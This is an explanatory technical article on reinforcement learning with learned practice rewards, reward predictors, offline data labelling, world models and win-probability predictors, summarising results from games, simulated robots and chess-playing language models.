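- The meta-gradient agent practised on the output of a network whose weights kept changing so that practice would do more to improve match play.

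The random-reward agent was a control. If it had done as well as the meta-gradient agent, any benefit would have come from the extra activity and not from the reward.

The flag lets an agent learn one policy for practice and another for matches. Practice can therefore help match play only through the network weights the two policies share. An agent could become excellent at hitting a ball against a wall without getting better at Pong.

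### The order of the results

Each result is an average of ten runs with different random seeds. Rajendran and colleagues present learning curves and no table of scores, so readers can see which agent did better but not by exactly how much.

For a given number of matches, the meta-gradient agent learned faster than the match-only agent in both games. The random-reward agent did very poorly compared with the meta-gradient agent, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. In Pong, the reward-prediction agent also did worse than the meta-gradient agent. In PacMan, it learned much faster than the meta-gradient agent at first but settled slightly below it. Someone who could run only a few matches might therefore prefer the predictor in PacMan.

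The comparison may favour the meta-gradient method somewhat. Rajendran and colleagues tuned two of that method's settings for each game and report no similar tuning for the predictor. They also don't describe how they fitted the predictor, for example which loss they used or whether they oversampled the moments when the score changed.

### How the meta-gradient method works

The method adapts an algorithm from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018), which learns an extra reward and adds it to the true one. The idea is that every real learner has limited time, memory and data, so it may earn more true reward by training on a different reward. Unscored practice has no true reward, so the agent trains on the learned reward alone. That reward is not restricted to the potential-based form, so it can change which policy is best during practice.

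Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network and η for the weights of the practice-reward network. *J*^ex is the expected return in matches, measured in true reward, and *J*^in is the expected return in practice, measured in the learned reward. The agent improves its policy by following the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected return fastest:

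$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

In words, the update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return *G_t* that followed it. One round of the method makes three updates. The agent first learns from a match, then learns from practice, and finally adjusts the practice reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha_m \nabla_\theta J^{ex}(\theta)$$

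$$\theta'' = \theta' + \alpha_p \nabla_{\theta'} J^{in}(\theta')$$

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta J^{ex}(\theta'')$$

The constants α_m, α_p and β set the size of each step. The last update is the *meta-gradient*. The practice reward has no direct effect on match scores, since the agent never receives it during a match. It affects them only by changing what the agent learns in practice, which is to say by changing θ″. The chain rule of calculus separates this effect into two factors:

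$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}(\theta'') = \nabla_\eta \theta'' \; \nabla_{\theta''} J^{ex}(\theta'')$$

The factor on the right is the ordinary policy gradient for matches, and it gives the changes to the policy that would raise the match score. The factor on the left describes how the policy would have come out of practice if the practice reward had been slightly different. For a practice action *a_t*, it is

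$$\nabla_\eta \theta'' \approx \alpha_p \left(\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t} \nabla_\eta r^{in}_\eta(s_i, a_i)\right) \nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For example, suppose the policy has only two weights and the gradient of the match score is (1, −0.5), so the score would improve if the first weight rose and the second fell. If rewarding an action in practice would shift the weights by (0.2, 0.1), the dot product of the gradient and this shift is (1 × 0.2) + (−0.5 × 0.1) = 0.15. This is positive, so the method raises the practice reward for that action. If rewarding another action would shift the weights by (−0.1, 0.3), the dot product is (1 × −0.1) + (−0.5 × 0.3) = −0.25, so the method lowers the reward for that action.

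The meta-gradient network is trained to output practice rewards that lead to better matches, even if that means rewarding situations that never lead to a score or giving no reward in ones that do. The match reward is never a target for its output, whereas a reward predictor is trained to bring its output closer to the observed score.

The agent needs match data to estimate the match gradient after practice. It can wait for the next match, or it can reuse an earlier one. A2C updates the policy many times within a practice episode, so in Pong and PacMan the agent reused stored data, up to 12,000 match samples in Pong and 4,000 in PacMan. An older policy had produced those samples, which calls for a correction known as *importance sampling*. In the version that Zheng and colleagues give, the estimate for each stored action is

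$$G^{ex}(s_t, a_t) \, \frac{\nabla_{\theta''} \pi_{\theta''}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Rajendran and colleagues print this ratio with logarithms of the probabilities, which appears to be a slip.

The method's equations follow the effect of one practice update at a time, so a practice reward that helps only after many updates may get little credit. The method also needs a usable gradient from the matches. If the match reward is very rare or late, the agent has little evidence about whether practice helped. Rajendran and colleagues call this a significant remaining challenge.

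### The best practice reward changes as the agent learns

Rajendran and colleagues first tried the meta-gradient method in a corridor of eight squares, with trash at the left end and a bin at the right end. The agent starts at the left carrying trash and can move left or right. It earns +1 for bringing trash to the bin and can return to the left end for more. An episode lasts 45 to 50 steps, long enough for about three deliveries. The agent practices for three episodes in the same corridor before each match. It soon learned to make one delivery per match, and after about 100 matches it began to make two.

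To find out which practice reward suited each stage, the researchers stopped updating the policy at match 1 and again at match 200. Each time, they let the practice reward keep adjusting until it settled.

At match 1, the reward was higher toward the right end of the corridor, whether or not the agent was carrying trash. This encourages a beginner to walk from left to right, which is all it needs to do to make a first delivery. The reward describes the task poorly, because an agent that maximised it would presumably go to the bin and stay there. But a beginner has not yet learned to reach the bin, so the flaw does little harm at that stage.

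At match 200, the agent could reliably deliver once and needed to learn to go back for more. The highest reward was now at the left end without trash. Since the agent starts there with trash, it can reach that state only by delivering the trash and coming back. (The paper's text and its figure caption disagree about whether dark squares mean high or low reward. This account follows the text.)

The true reward was +1 for a delivery throughout. The corridor experiment did not include a reward predictor, but an accurate one would have rewarded deliveries equally at match 1 and match 200. This stability is also a limitation here, because the predictor can't shift its emphasis to whatever the agent has yet to learn.

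Research on language models supports the general claim that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward useful. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network fitted to human judgements of which answers are better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly leads to slow learning if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the language model is currently likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and a reward model that suits one language model may barely help another. In their experiments, training on a proxy sometimes worked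 better than training on the true reward.

Some errors in the reward can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified type of policy, that training can stall around a mediocre answer if the policy already favours it over the best one. Giving the mediocre answer an incorrectly low reward steers the policy away from it. These results concern single answers to prompts rather than practice between matches, but as in the corridor experiment, how useful a reward is depends on what the learner currently does.

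### Why the predictor suited PacMan better than Pong

In PacMan, eating a pellet earns points in a match, and practice has the same pellets but no ghosts. Removing the ghosts doesn't change what a pellet is worth, so a predictor that has learned to associate eating pellets with reward can also give the right reward in practice. Rajendran and colleagues expected the predictor to do well for this reason and call pellets a very good practice reward when there are no ghosts.

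The reason for the weaker result in Pong is less certain. The paper does not show the predictor's outputs during practice, so this explanation is an inference. A player wins a point in Pong when the opponent misses. A wall never misses, so the event that earns a positive reward in matches cannot happen during practice. The agent can still miss the ball, so an accurate predictor could penalise misses, which would help a beginner learn to return the ball. But once the agent returned every ball, an accurate predictor would output zero at every step, leaving the agent nothing more to learn from it. This is an extreme case of the low variance that Razin and colleagues describe.

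The predictor may also be inaccurate. In a match, a ball that reaches the far edge of the screen has got past the opponent, so a predictor that relied on the ball's position might output a reward each time the ball reached the wall. This mistake might help, since the agent has to return the ball to earn the next bounce. The predictor may also never have learned the match reward well. Points in Pong are probably much rarer than pellets in PacMan, and Lee and colleagues found in their work on smoothing that reward predictors tend to miss rare rewards.

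Letting the agent practise against the usual opponent with the score hidden would help narrow down these explanations. If the predictor then did well, the wall would be the cause. If it still did badly, the cause would more likely be how the predictor was fitted or the match reward itself. The published comparisons don't include this test.

Rajendran and colleagues conjecture more broadly that their own method learned better practice rewards in the end because it can adapt the reward over the agent's whole lifetime and accounts for how changes made during practice affect the match policy. The predictor can do neither. This would fit the late reversal in PacMan. A beginner gains most from learning to find pellets, which the predictor rewards. A better player's remaining losses are more likely to involve ghosts, and a reward for pellets in an empty maze might even encourage routes that are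 dangerous in a match. Rajendran and colleagues say that further study is needed to understand when each method learns faster, and suggest that the answer may depend on how the practice environment relates to the match.

### Practice compared with extra matches

Comparing agents after the same number of matches gives the practising agents more total experience. That is the right comparison when matches are scarce, as they are for an office robot that works fixed hours during the day and practises in the evening. Skipping practice would not give the robot more working hours.

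Rajendran and colleagues also compared agents after the same total number of time steps, so that the match-only agent spent the practice time on additional matches. In PacMan, practice was no substitute for the extra matches, which is unsurprising because good play depends heavily on where the ghosts are. The comparison is also demanding, because the practicing agent spends 300 steps on practice for every match of at most 200 steps, so the match-only agent gets at least two and a half times as much match experience.

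In Pong, however, the meta-gradient agent learned to play matches faster than the agent that spent all its time playing them. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that returning the ball is easier to learn against a wall than against an opponent, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. When they added random noise to the way an environment responds to actions, agents trained without the noise could do better in the noisy version than agents trained in it. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a wall simplifies Pong more drastically than removing noise does.

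### Limits and later work

Two simple games provide limited evidence for choosing between the methods in general. In both games, the designers made practice by removing a difficulty from the match, and the reward predictor succeeded more clearly where practice kept the scoring events. The experiments don't vary the size of the difference between practice and match, so they can't show how large it can be before either method stops helping. They also don't include a comparison with a hand-written practice reward, such as a point for every returned ball. A designer could easily write one for Pong, so it is unclear whether learning the reward was worth the effort there.

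More recent work has extended the idea of judging a training signal by how well agents learn from it. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used meta-gradients from a large population of agents to learn an entire learning rule, which performed well in environments it wasn't trained on. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that one version of the rule took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Gaspard repeated the procedure on a small scale with sixteen randomly generated games. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games but trailed DQN, a standard algorithm, on most of them. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the meta-gradient so that it works with any reinforcement learning agent, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) suggests using language models in the search for new algorithms.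 In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents extra rewards for simple events, such as picking up an object, and searched for the rewards that helped them learn two tasks. On a new task, the selected reward raised the average success rate during training from 0.4% to 46%. But when Metoyer added an action that let agents collect the extra reward directly, average success on one of the original tasks fell from 83% to 14%. The search had never included such a shortcut, so it could not favour rewards that resisted one.

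## Using predicted rewards in new environments, logged data and simulation

In Pong and PacMan, the predictor scored practice in a simplified copy of the game it had learned from. Researchers have also used predictors to score behaviour in environments that look or behave differently, recordings that nobody scored at the time, and events simulated by a neural network. Each use requires the predictor to generalise in a different way, and its mistakes do more harm in some uses than in others.

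### New environments

Finn and colleagues tested whether a reward learned in easy, labelled conditions still works in harder, unlabelled ones. They used four simulated tasks:

- **Obstacle:** A point-like robot moves around an obstacle to a goal. The obstacle's height is 0.2 in the labelled conditions and 0.5 in the unlabelled ones, and the robot can't observe it.
- **Reacher:** A two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The arm's mass goes up to 70 in the labelled conditions and 7,000 in the unlabelled ones.
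- **Reacher with camera:** The same arm gets an image of the scene instead of the target's coordinates, and the range of target positions changes.
- **Half-cheetah:** A running robot jumps over a wall in one-tenth of normal gravity. The wall is 0.2 metres high in the labelled conditions and 0.5 metres in the unlabelled ones.

One agent trained only in the labelled conditions. A second fitted a network to the labelled rewards and used its output as the reward in the unlabelled conditions, a method Finn and colleagues call reward regression. A third used their own method, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G). A fourth had the true reward in both the easy and hard conditions. The table gives their success rates over a wide range of easy and hard conditions.

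| Task | Labelled conditions only | Reward regression | S3G | True reward throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reacher | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Reacher with camera | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

Regression helped on the half-cheetah and hurt on the obstacle task and the ordinary reacher. The results with the true reward suggest why, although Finn and colleagues don't make this argument. On the half-cheetah, practising with the true reward raised success by 30 percentage points, so even an imperfect copy of the reward could help, and it added 17 points. On the reacher, the true reward added only 5 points, so a modest prediction error could outweigh the gain. Such errors are likely because a much heavier arm moves through positions and speeds that the labelled data may not contain.

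On the obstacle task, by contrast, the true reward did badly. The agent that practised in the hard conditions with the true reward succeeded 36% of the time, against 65% for the agent that never practised in them. Regression came within 7 points of the true reward, so prediction error probably explains little of its failure, and the predictor seems to have learned a reward that was a poor guide.

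S3G did better than training on the true reward on both of these tasks. Finn and colleagues attribute this to shaping: the S3G reward may have led the agent to the goal more gradually. As in the meta-gradient experiments, the true reward isn't always the best one for training a limited agent. Having more experience may also have helped S3G. On the reacher, it used 900 unlabelled and 200 labelled samples, while the agent with the true reward used 300 in all.

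S3G relies on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The examples usually come from a human expert, but S3G uses the agent's own runs from the labelled conditions. It assumes that the probability of a run τ rises exponentially with its total reward:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\tilde R_\phi(\tau)\right)$$

Here R̃ is the learned reward, φ is the network's weights, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To make the good runs as probable as possible, the trainer adjusts the weights to maximise

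$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau \in D}\tilde R_\phi(\tau) - \log Z$$

where *D* is the set of good runs. The trainer can't calculate *Z* exactly and estimates it from sampled runs, including those of the current policy in the hard conditions. The first term therefore raises the reward of the good runs, and the second lowers the reward of whatever the current policy is doing instead.

If the network gives a high reward for pressing against the obstacle, the policy will learn to press against it, the new runs will increase the estimate of *Z*, and the next update will lower the reward for pressing. Regression can't correct this error, because its network never trains on the unlabelled runs. But S3G needs good runs to start from, and it infers what was good about them without using the reward labels directly.

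### A change of appearance only

Predicted rewards transfer more easily when the new environment differs only in appearance. Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, studied agents that see only camera images and encounter new backgrounds, colours or camera angles. The states, the effects of actions and the true reward stay the same, so the predictor only has to recognise the same situations in images that look different.

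Predicted Reward Fine-tuning trains a policy and a reward predictor at the same time in the original environment. It then freezes the predictor and continues training the policy in the new environment, using the predicted rewards.

Wang and colleagues expected the predictor to cope with the change better than the policy. A wrong action can put a robot in an unusual position, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too, so a policy's errors build up over an episode. Random errors in the reward are less serious because training averages over many of them. Some systematic errors are harmless as well. When they changed the background behind a simulated walking robot, the predictions became noisier but still followed the true reward roughly along a straight line:

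$$\hat r = kr + b, \quad k > 0$$

With *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, for example, true rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.3 and 0.6. Both predictions are wrong, but the same policy is still best. This holds only if episodes have equal length, because otherwise a positive *b* would reward stalling.

The tests covered six simulated control tasks, each with an easy and a hard video playing in the background. The starting policy had already been trained on altered images to make it more robust. Fine-tuning on predicted rewards gave the highest average score of the five methods in 10 of the 12 cases. Some margins were negligible, such as 826 against 825 for swinging up a pole with the easy video. The gain was much larger for balancing a pole with the hard video, where the score rose from 303 to 860.

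The method did worst on running with the hard video, where the score fell from 171 to 154, a drop well within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward errors were too large for the predictions to be useful there. In a separate test with adjustable distractions, the average improvement was about 70% at the second-highest level and smaller at the highest, where the predictions were less accurate.

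Wang and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to move a robot arm to a red disc, then fine-tuned it on a real arm without true rewards. Its success rate rose from 52% to 68% (from 13 to 17 of 25 attempts), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They warn that a larger change in appearance could make the fine-tuned policy worse than the original, and they leave detecting such cases to future work.

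### Logged data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. This is attractive in robotics and healthcare, where letting a half-trained policy act may be expensive or unethical. The recordings often lack rewards, so a person scores some of them and a predictor scores the rest. The predictor has to generalise to recordings of other behaviour, which may be clumsier or aimed at a different task. However, it never has to score situations newly discovered by the policy, because the dataset is fixed.

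In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tried this with a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as putting an object into a box and stacking a banana. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. The true reward was 1 when the task was solved and 0 otherwise, and they hid it except for a small number of labels.

Some labels showed that an episode was successful but not when it succeeded. For these episodes, the researchers assumed a reward of 0 up to a chosen time step and 1 after it. They assumed a reward of 0 throughout every unlabelled episode. Many of these guesses were wrong, since some unlabelled episodes were successful too. The researchers therefore split the data in half, trained a predictor on each half, used each predictor to relabel the other half, and repeated the process. Each predictor relabelled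 only data it hadn't trained on, so it couldn't simply repeat errors it had memorised.

With 181 to 371 labelled episodes per task, policies trained on these predictions were among the best in all four tasks and sometimes came close to policies trained on the true reward. Policies that directly imitated the successful episodes scored only one-third to two-thirds as high as those trained on the true reward.

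The other kind of label gave the reward at every time step, but for only 16 to 47 episodes per task. This worked about as well, provided the predictor also trained on the unlabelled episodes with an assumed reward of 0. A predictor trained on the labelled episodes alone was much less reliable and seldom did as well even with eight times as many labels. The labelled episodes were all successes, so the unlabelled ones probably helped by giving the predictor examples of failure.

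The predictors didn't have to be very accurate to produce good policies. Konyushkova and colleagues measured how well each one distinguished successful time steps from unsuccessful ones, and found that this was only loosely related to the quality of the resulting policy. Predictors that scored very high on this measure reliably produced good policies, but some that scored low did too.

The results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. CRR did almost as well on predicted rewards as on true ones. D4PG learned nothing useful from predicted rewards, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks with true rewards. The researchers suggest that CRR is more robust because it mostly imitates the recorded actions and uses the rewards only to decide which ones to imitate more strongly.

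### Labelling everything as zero

Sometimes a predictor isn't needed. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabelled transition a reward of 0, the lowest reward in their tasks, and often got better results than with a learned reward. How well this works depends largely on which rewards are missing. In the plant-watering experiment, entering zeros for unseen rewards distorted the robot's behaviour.

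Suppose a fraction *f* of the recordings of an action are labelled with the true reward *r* and the rest have 0. The average recorded reward is then *f* × *r*. If *f* is the same for every action, all rewards shrink by the same proportion and the ranking of actions stays the same. With one recording in ten labelled, actions worth 1 and 0.5 average 0.1 and 0.05. But if every recording of the worse action were labelled and only a tenth of those of the better one, the worse action would average 0.5 and the better one 0.1, so the agent would choose the worse action. The watering robot had this problem, since only its monitored actions had true rewards.

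Even when zeros distort the reward, the additional data may be worth it. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_\beta) + \text{improvement} - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error}$$

*J* is a policy's expected return, π is the learned policy, and π_β is the average behaviour in the combined data. The improvement is the return that offline learning adds to that behaviour. Reward bias is the loss in return from wrong labels, and sampling error is the loss from having too few recordings of a situation. Unlabelled data reduces the sampling error and covers more situations, but it may increase the reward bias. The bound on the sampling error grows with the square of the task's effective length, 1/(1 − γ), while the reward bias grows linearly. The benefit of extra data is therefore most likely to outweigh the added bias in long tasks.

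The table shows some of their results. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Each agent had 10,000 labelled transitions and a much larger unlabelled set.

| Task | Behaviour in labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros | Reward predictor | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Expert | Medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
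| AntMaze | Expert | Large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper | Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| Hopper | Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | Not reported | 38.9 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | Not reported | 102.8 |

In the medium maze, labelling the extra data with zero reward worked almost as well as using the true rewards, so the agent needed more experience of the maze much more than it needed correct labels. Zeros also worked when the unlabelled recordings came from an expert and the labelled ones were random, even though the expert's successes then received no reward. This works because offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, most of which was good.

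Labelling the added data with zero rewards lowered the score in two of the cases, for different reasons. When mediocre hopping was added to the expert data, the score fell from 77.1 to 64.4, but true rewards gave 64.6, so the mediocre behaviour caused the drop rather than the labels. When random movement was added to mediocre data, zero rewards lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9 while true rewards raised it to 38.9, so the wrong labels were to blame. Yu and colleagues raised the scores to 78.3 and 33.2 by using only the unlabelled transitions with a high estimated value.

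The reward predictor did worse than zeros in all four cases where Yu and colleagues report it. They suspect that it couldn't generalise from so few labels. They also point out that zeros can only underestimate a reward, whereas a predictor can overestimate it, and training draws the policy towards whatever the predictor overestimates. On four tasks with doors and drawers, policies trained with the predictor succeeded 41.0% of the time on average, against 56.4% with zeros, but on closing a door they succeeded 99.3% of the time, against 12.3% with zeros.

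It isn't clear why predictors did so much better in Konyushkova and colleagues' experiments than in Yu and colleagues'. Konyushkova and colleagues' best predictors learned from both labelled and unlabelled episodes, whereas Yu and colleagues' predictor used only labelled data. This can't fully explain the difference, because two other methods in the maze comparison also used unlabelled data, as examples of failure, and still scored 0. The two teams also used different offline algorithms, which may matter just as much, given how differently CRR and D4PG responded to the same predictions. Constant rewards didn't always work for Konyushkova and colleagues. An agent given a reward of 1 throughout the successful episodes and 0 everywhere else did well at putting an object into a box but worse than plain imitation on two other tasks.

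### Simulated experience

A *world model* is a learned simulation of an environment, like the one in which DreamerV3 trains its policy. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the standard form as a model that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state or a sequence of later ones. Policy training starts from a real recorded situation. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state, and a reward predictor scores it. After a number of these steps, the trainer updates the policy as if the predicted events had really happened.

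Only the real recordings have rewards, so the predictor has to generalise from real observations to generated ones, and from the recorded behaviour to the new policy's behaviour. Errors in the world model and the reward predictor can also combine. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot has grasped a cup, even a perfect reward predictor will reward the grasp.

In many of these systems, the reward predictor is a *head*, a small network that takes the world model's internal representation of the situation as input. The predictor can therefore benefit from data without rewards, because that data can still train the representation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, tested the effect of preventing either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the representation. DreamerV3 depended mostly on the reconstruction,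 which requires no rewards.

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, an open-world game in which players gather materials and build tools, by playing the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. The recordings included a log of game events, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks.

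Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the video. It then adds a reward head and a policy that imitates the human players, and finally trains the policy in imagined play. The reward head scores each imagined step, and a value head estimates the rewards that would come after the imagined play ends.

An overly optimistic world model would undermine this practice, and two design choices help to prevent that. Half of the training sequences show a player completing one of the tasks, so that the reward head has enough successes to learn from. The part of the network that predicts future events learns only from the other half, an ordinary sample of play, because otherwise it would predict success too often. It also doesn't receive the agent's task as an input. If it did, it might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them and predict a diamond regardless of what the agent did.

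During imagined practice, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one trained to imitate the players. The policy update also uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it should also stop a single inflated reward from dominating an update.

The agent was tested in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. An agent built on a large vision-language model and trained only to imitate the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practising in imagination improved on imitation at every milestone compared, and the gains were largest at the harder ones.

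These results don't separate the reward head's mistakes from the world model's. When a person played inside the world model, it simulated 14 of 16 tasks correctly, including building walls and riding boats. But it uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change. These inventory errors could affect the rewards, since many of the goals are to obtain an item.

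Robotics researchers have combined world models with several sources of reward. *VLAW* (2026) labels real attempts as successes or failures and adds imagined attempts that begin from real starting states. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses a world model to generate video of what the robot would do and a vision-language model to judge the result.

*RISE* (2026) instead estimates the value of each imagined image, and the reward is the increase in that estimate since the start of a short sequence of actions. If the estimate starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.5 and then 0.6, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.2. Their average, 0.15, determines how strongly training favours the sequence.

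### Reward models for many robots

The predictors described so far each served one environment or a small family of tasks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two general reward models on 45,000 scored episodes from many robots and tasks. Each model takes a video of a complete attempt and the task instruction, and outputs a progress score from 1 to 5. Each attempt gets only one score, so the reward is still sparse in time, but it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

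On three simulated tasks, reward models were trained to predict either success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress on a five-point scale. Robots trained on either kind of predicted progress learned nearly as well as robots trained on true success or failure, while those trained on predicted success or failure did much worse. One possible reason is that wrongly predicting success changes the reward from 0 to 1, whereas many mistakes on a progress scale are smaller.

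Across the three tasks, the reward models' accuracy on episodes held back from training also had a correlation of 0.83 with the robot's final performance. Konyushkova and colleagues had found a much weaker relationship, perhaps because their offline algorithm stayed close to recorded actions and so had fewer chances to act on a wrong reward. The robots in the newer experiment generated their own attempts as they learned.

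Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on a plate might be paired with an instruction to put it in the sink. They also cut successful videos short to create examples of partial progress. Together these methods produced 54,135 examples.

They then compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, using scores that people had checked. No model did well on every task. Their own two models came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones, but had the advantage of being trained on data from the same collections as the test. In reinforcement learning on real robots, the robots succeeded more often with rewards from the larger of these two models than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, but did better still with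 human scores.

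## Predictors of the final result as training signals

A match-win predictor estimates the result before the match ends, whereas the robot reward models judged finished attempts. This can be useful when nobody can play the match to its end, or when the agent would learn too little from a single result at the end. Whether it helps depends on how well the result can be predicted from the current position, and on whether the agent can use the prediction to make better choices.

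### Standing in for the match

Honor of Kings is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Before a match, the teams take turns drafting ten characters, called heroes. Some heroes strengthen their teammates and others are effective against particular opponents, so the choices affect who wins. But the draft itself doesn't produce a winner, so a drafting program would have to play many full matches with a line-up to measure how good it is. That takes too much computing to repeat for every draft the program considers.

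*Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced those matches with a small network that predicts the first team's probability of winning from the ten heroes picked. One version was trained on 30 million matches that an AI system had played against itself, and another on 30 million matches between human players in the top 5%. The paper's drafting program, JueWuDraft, then trained against itself, searching through possible sequences of picks and treating the predicted probability for the finished line-ups as the result of the match. The reward was 2 × (probability − 0.5), so a predicted 60% chance of winning gave 0.2 and a certain loss would give −1.

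This is close to the easiest case for a match-win predictor. The network was trained on a large set of complete line-ups, and it scores only complete line-ups. It still has to generalise, because a pool of 102 heroes allows more than 5 quadrillion combinations.

JueWuDraft's line-ups had an average predicted win rate of 54.8% against those of DraftArtist, an earlier drafting program, when the predictor was trained on AI matches, and 52.5% when it was trained on human matches. In best-of-five series, where a team can't use the same hero twice, the figures were 60.1% and 54.7%. These are all predictions by the network that supplied the reward. If it overrates a line-up, JueWuDraft learns to draft that line-up and the reported win rate also rises. Chen and colleagues don't report results from matches played with the drafts.

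The two sets of matches also show that a win probability depends on who is playing. Heroes' win rates ranged from 26.4% to 81.9% in the AI matches but only from 41.4% to 55.4% in the human ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor doesn't account for differences between AI and human players, or between the styles of different human teams.

### When the position reveals little

Predicting the result is harder in the middle of a match. In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In 2017, researchers trained networks on 800,000 recorded human games to predict the winner from what one player could see at a single moment. The best network was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy was 50% in the first two minutes, no better than guessing, and still only 65% after 15 minutes.

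Some of this uncertainty is inherent in the game, since either player can win an evenly matched game at the start. The network also added some, because it had no memory of earlier moments and could wrongly favour a player whose opponent had a large hidden army. A better network might therefore extract more information about the result from the same positions.

If the reward is the change in the estimate, an estimate that stays at 0.5 during the opening gives the agent nothing to learn from, because every move gets zero reward, whether it was good or bad. Later rewards may also be tiny. If the eventual favourite's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.65 over 15 minutes and the agent takes three actions a second, the average reward is about 0.00006 per action. In practice the estimate would probably jump during battles, so much of the signal would come from a few moments and almost none from long stretches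 of preparation.

"StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" suggested using predictions of the final result to guide an agent but didn't test this. It did train agents on the game's running score, which is dense but isn't a forecast of the result. Most of those agents learned to leave their workers mining and build nothing. None of the paper's agents, including those trained on the final result, won a game against the easiest computer opponent.

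### Grading a language model's chess moves

Both players in chess can see the whole board, and a chess engine can evaluate as many positions as researchers want. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used these advantages to train language models on chess puzzles. The reward came from a 270-million-parameter network that estimates the chance of winning after a given move. Other researchers had trained the network on 15 billion pairs of positions and moves evaluated by Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, rather than on match results. The network solves 95.4% of puzzles by itself, and a predictor fitted to a limited number of match results is unlikely to reach that accuracy.

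In training, the language model received a position and a list of legal moves, reasoned in words, and chose a move. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The dense reward was the network's estimated chance of winning after the chosen move. Each episode lasted only one move, so "dense" here means that the reward distinguishes between wrong moves. The estimate itself was also safe to use as the reward, because the model could not collect it repeatedly by stalling within a single move.

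Dense rewards generally beat sparse ones, which failed completely for two of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. Much of this difference is probably due to how the training algorithm used the scores. It sampled eight answers to each puzzle and reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. If all eight are wrong, the sparse reward gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing about chess from them. The dense reward still scores a move that leaves a 60% chance of winning above one that leaves 20%.

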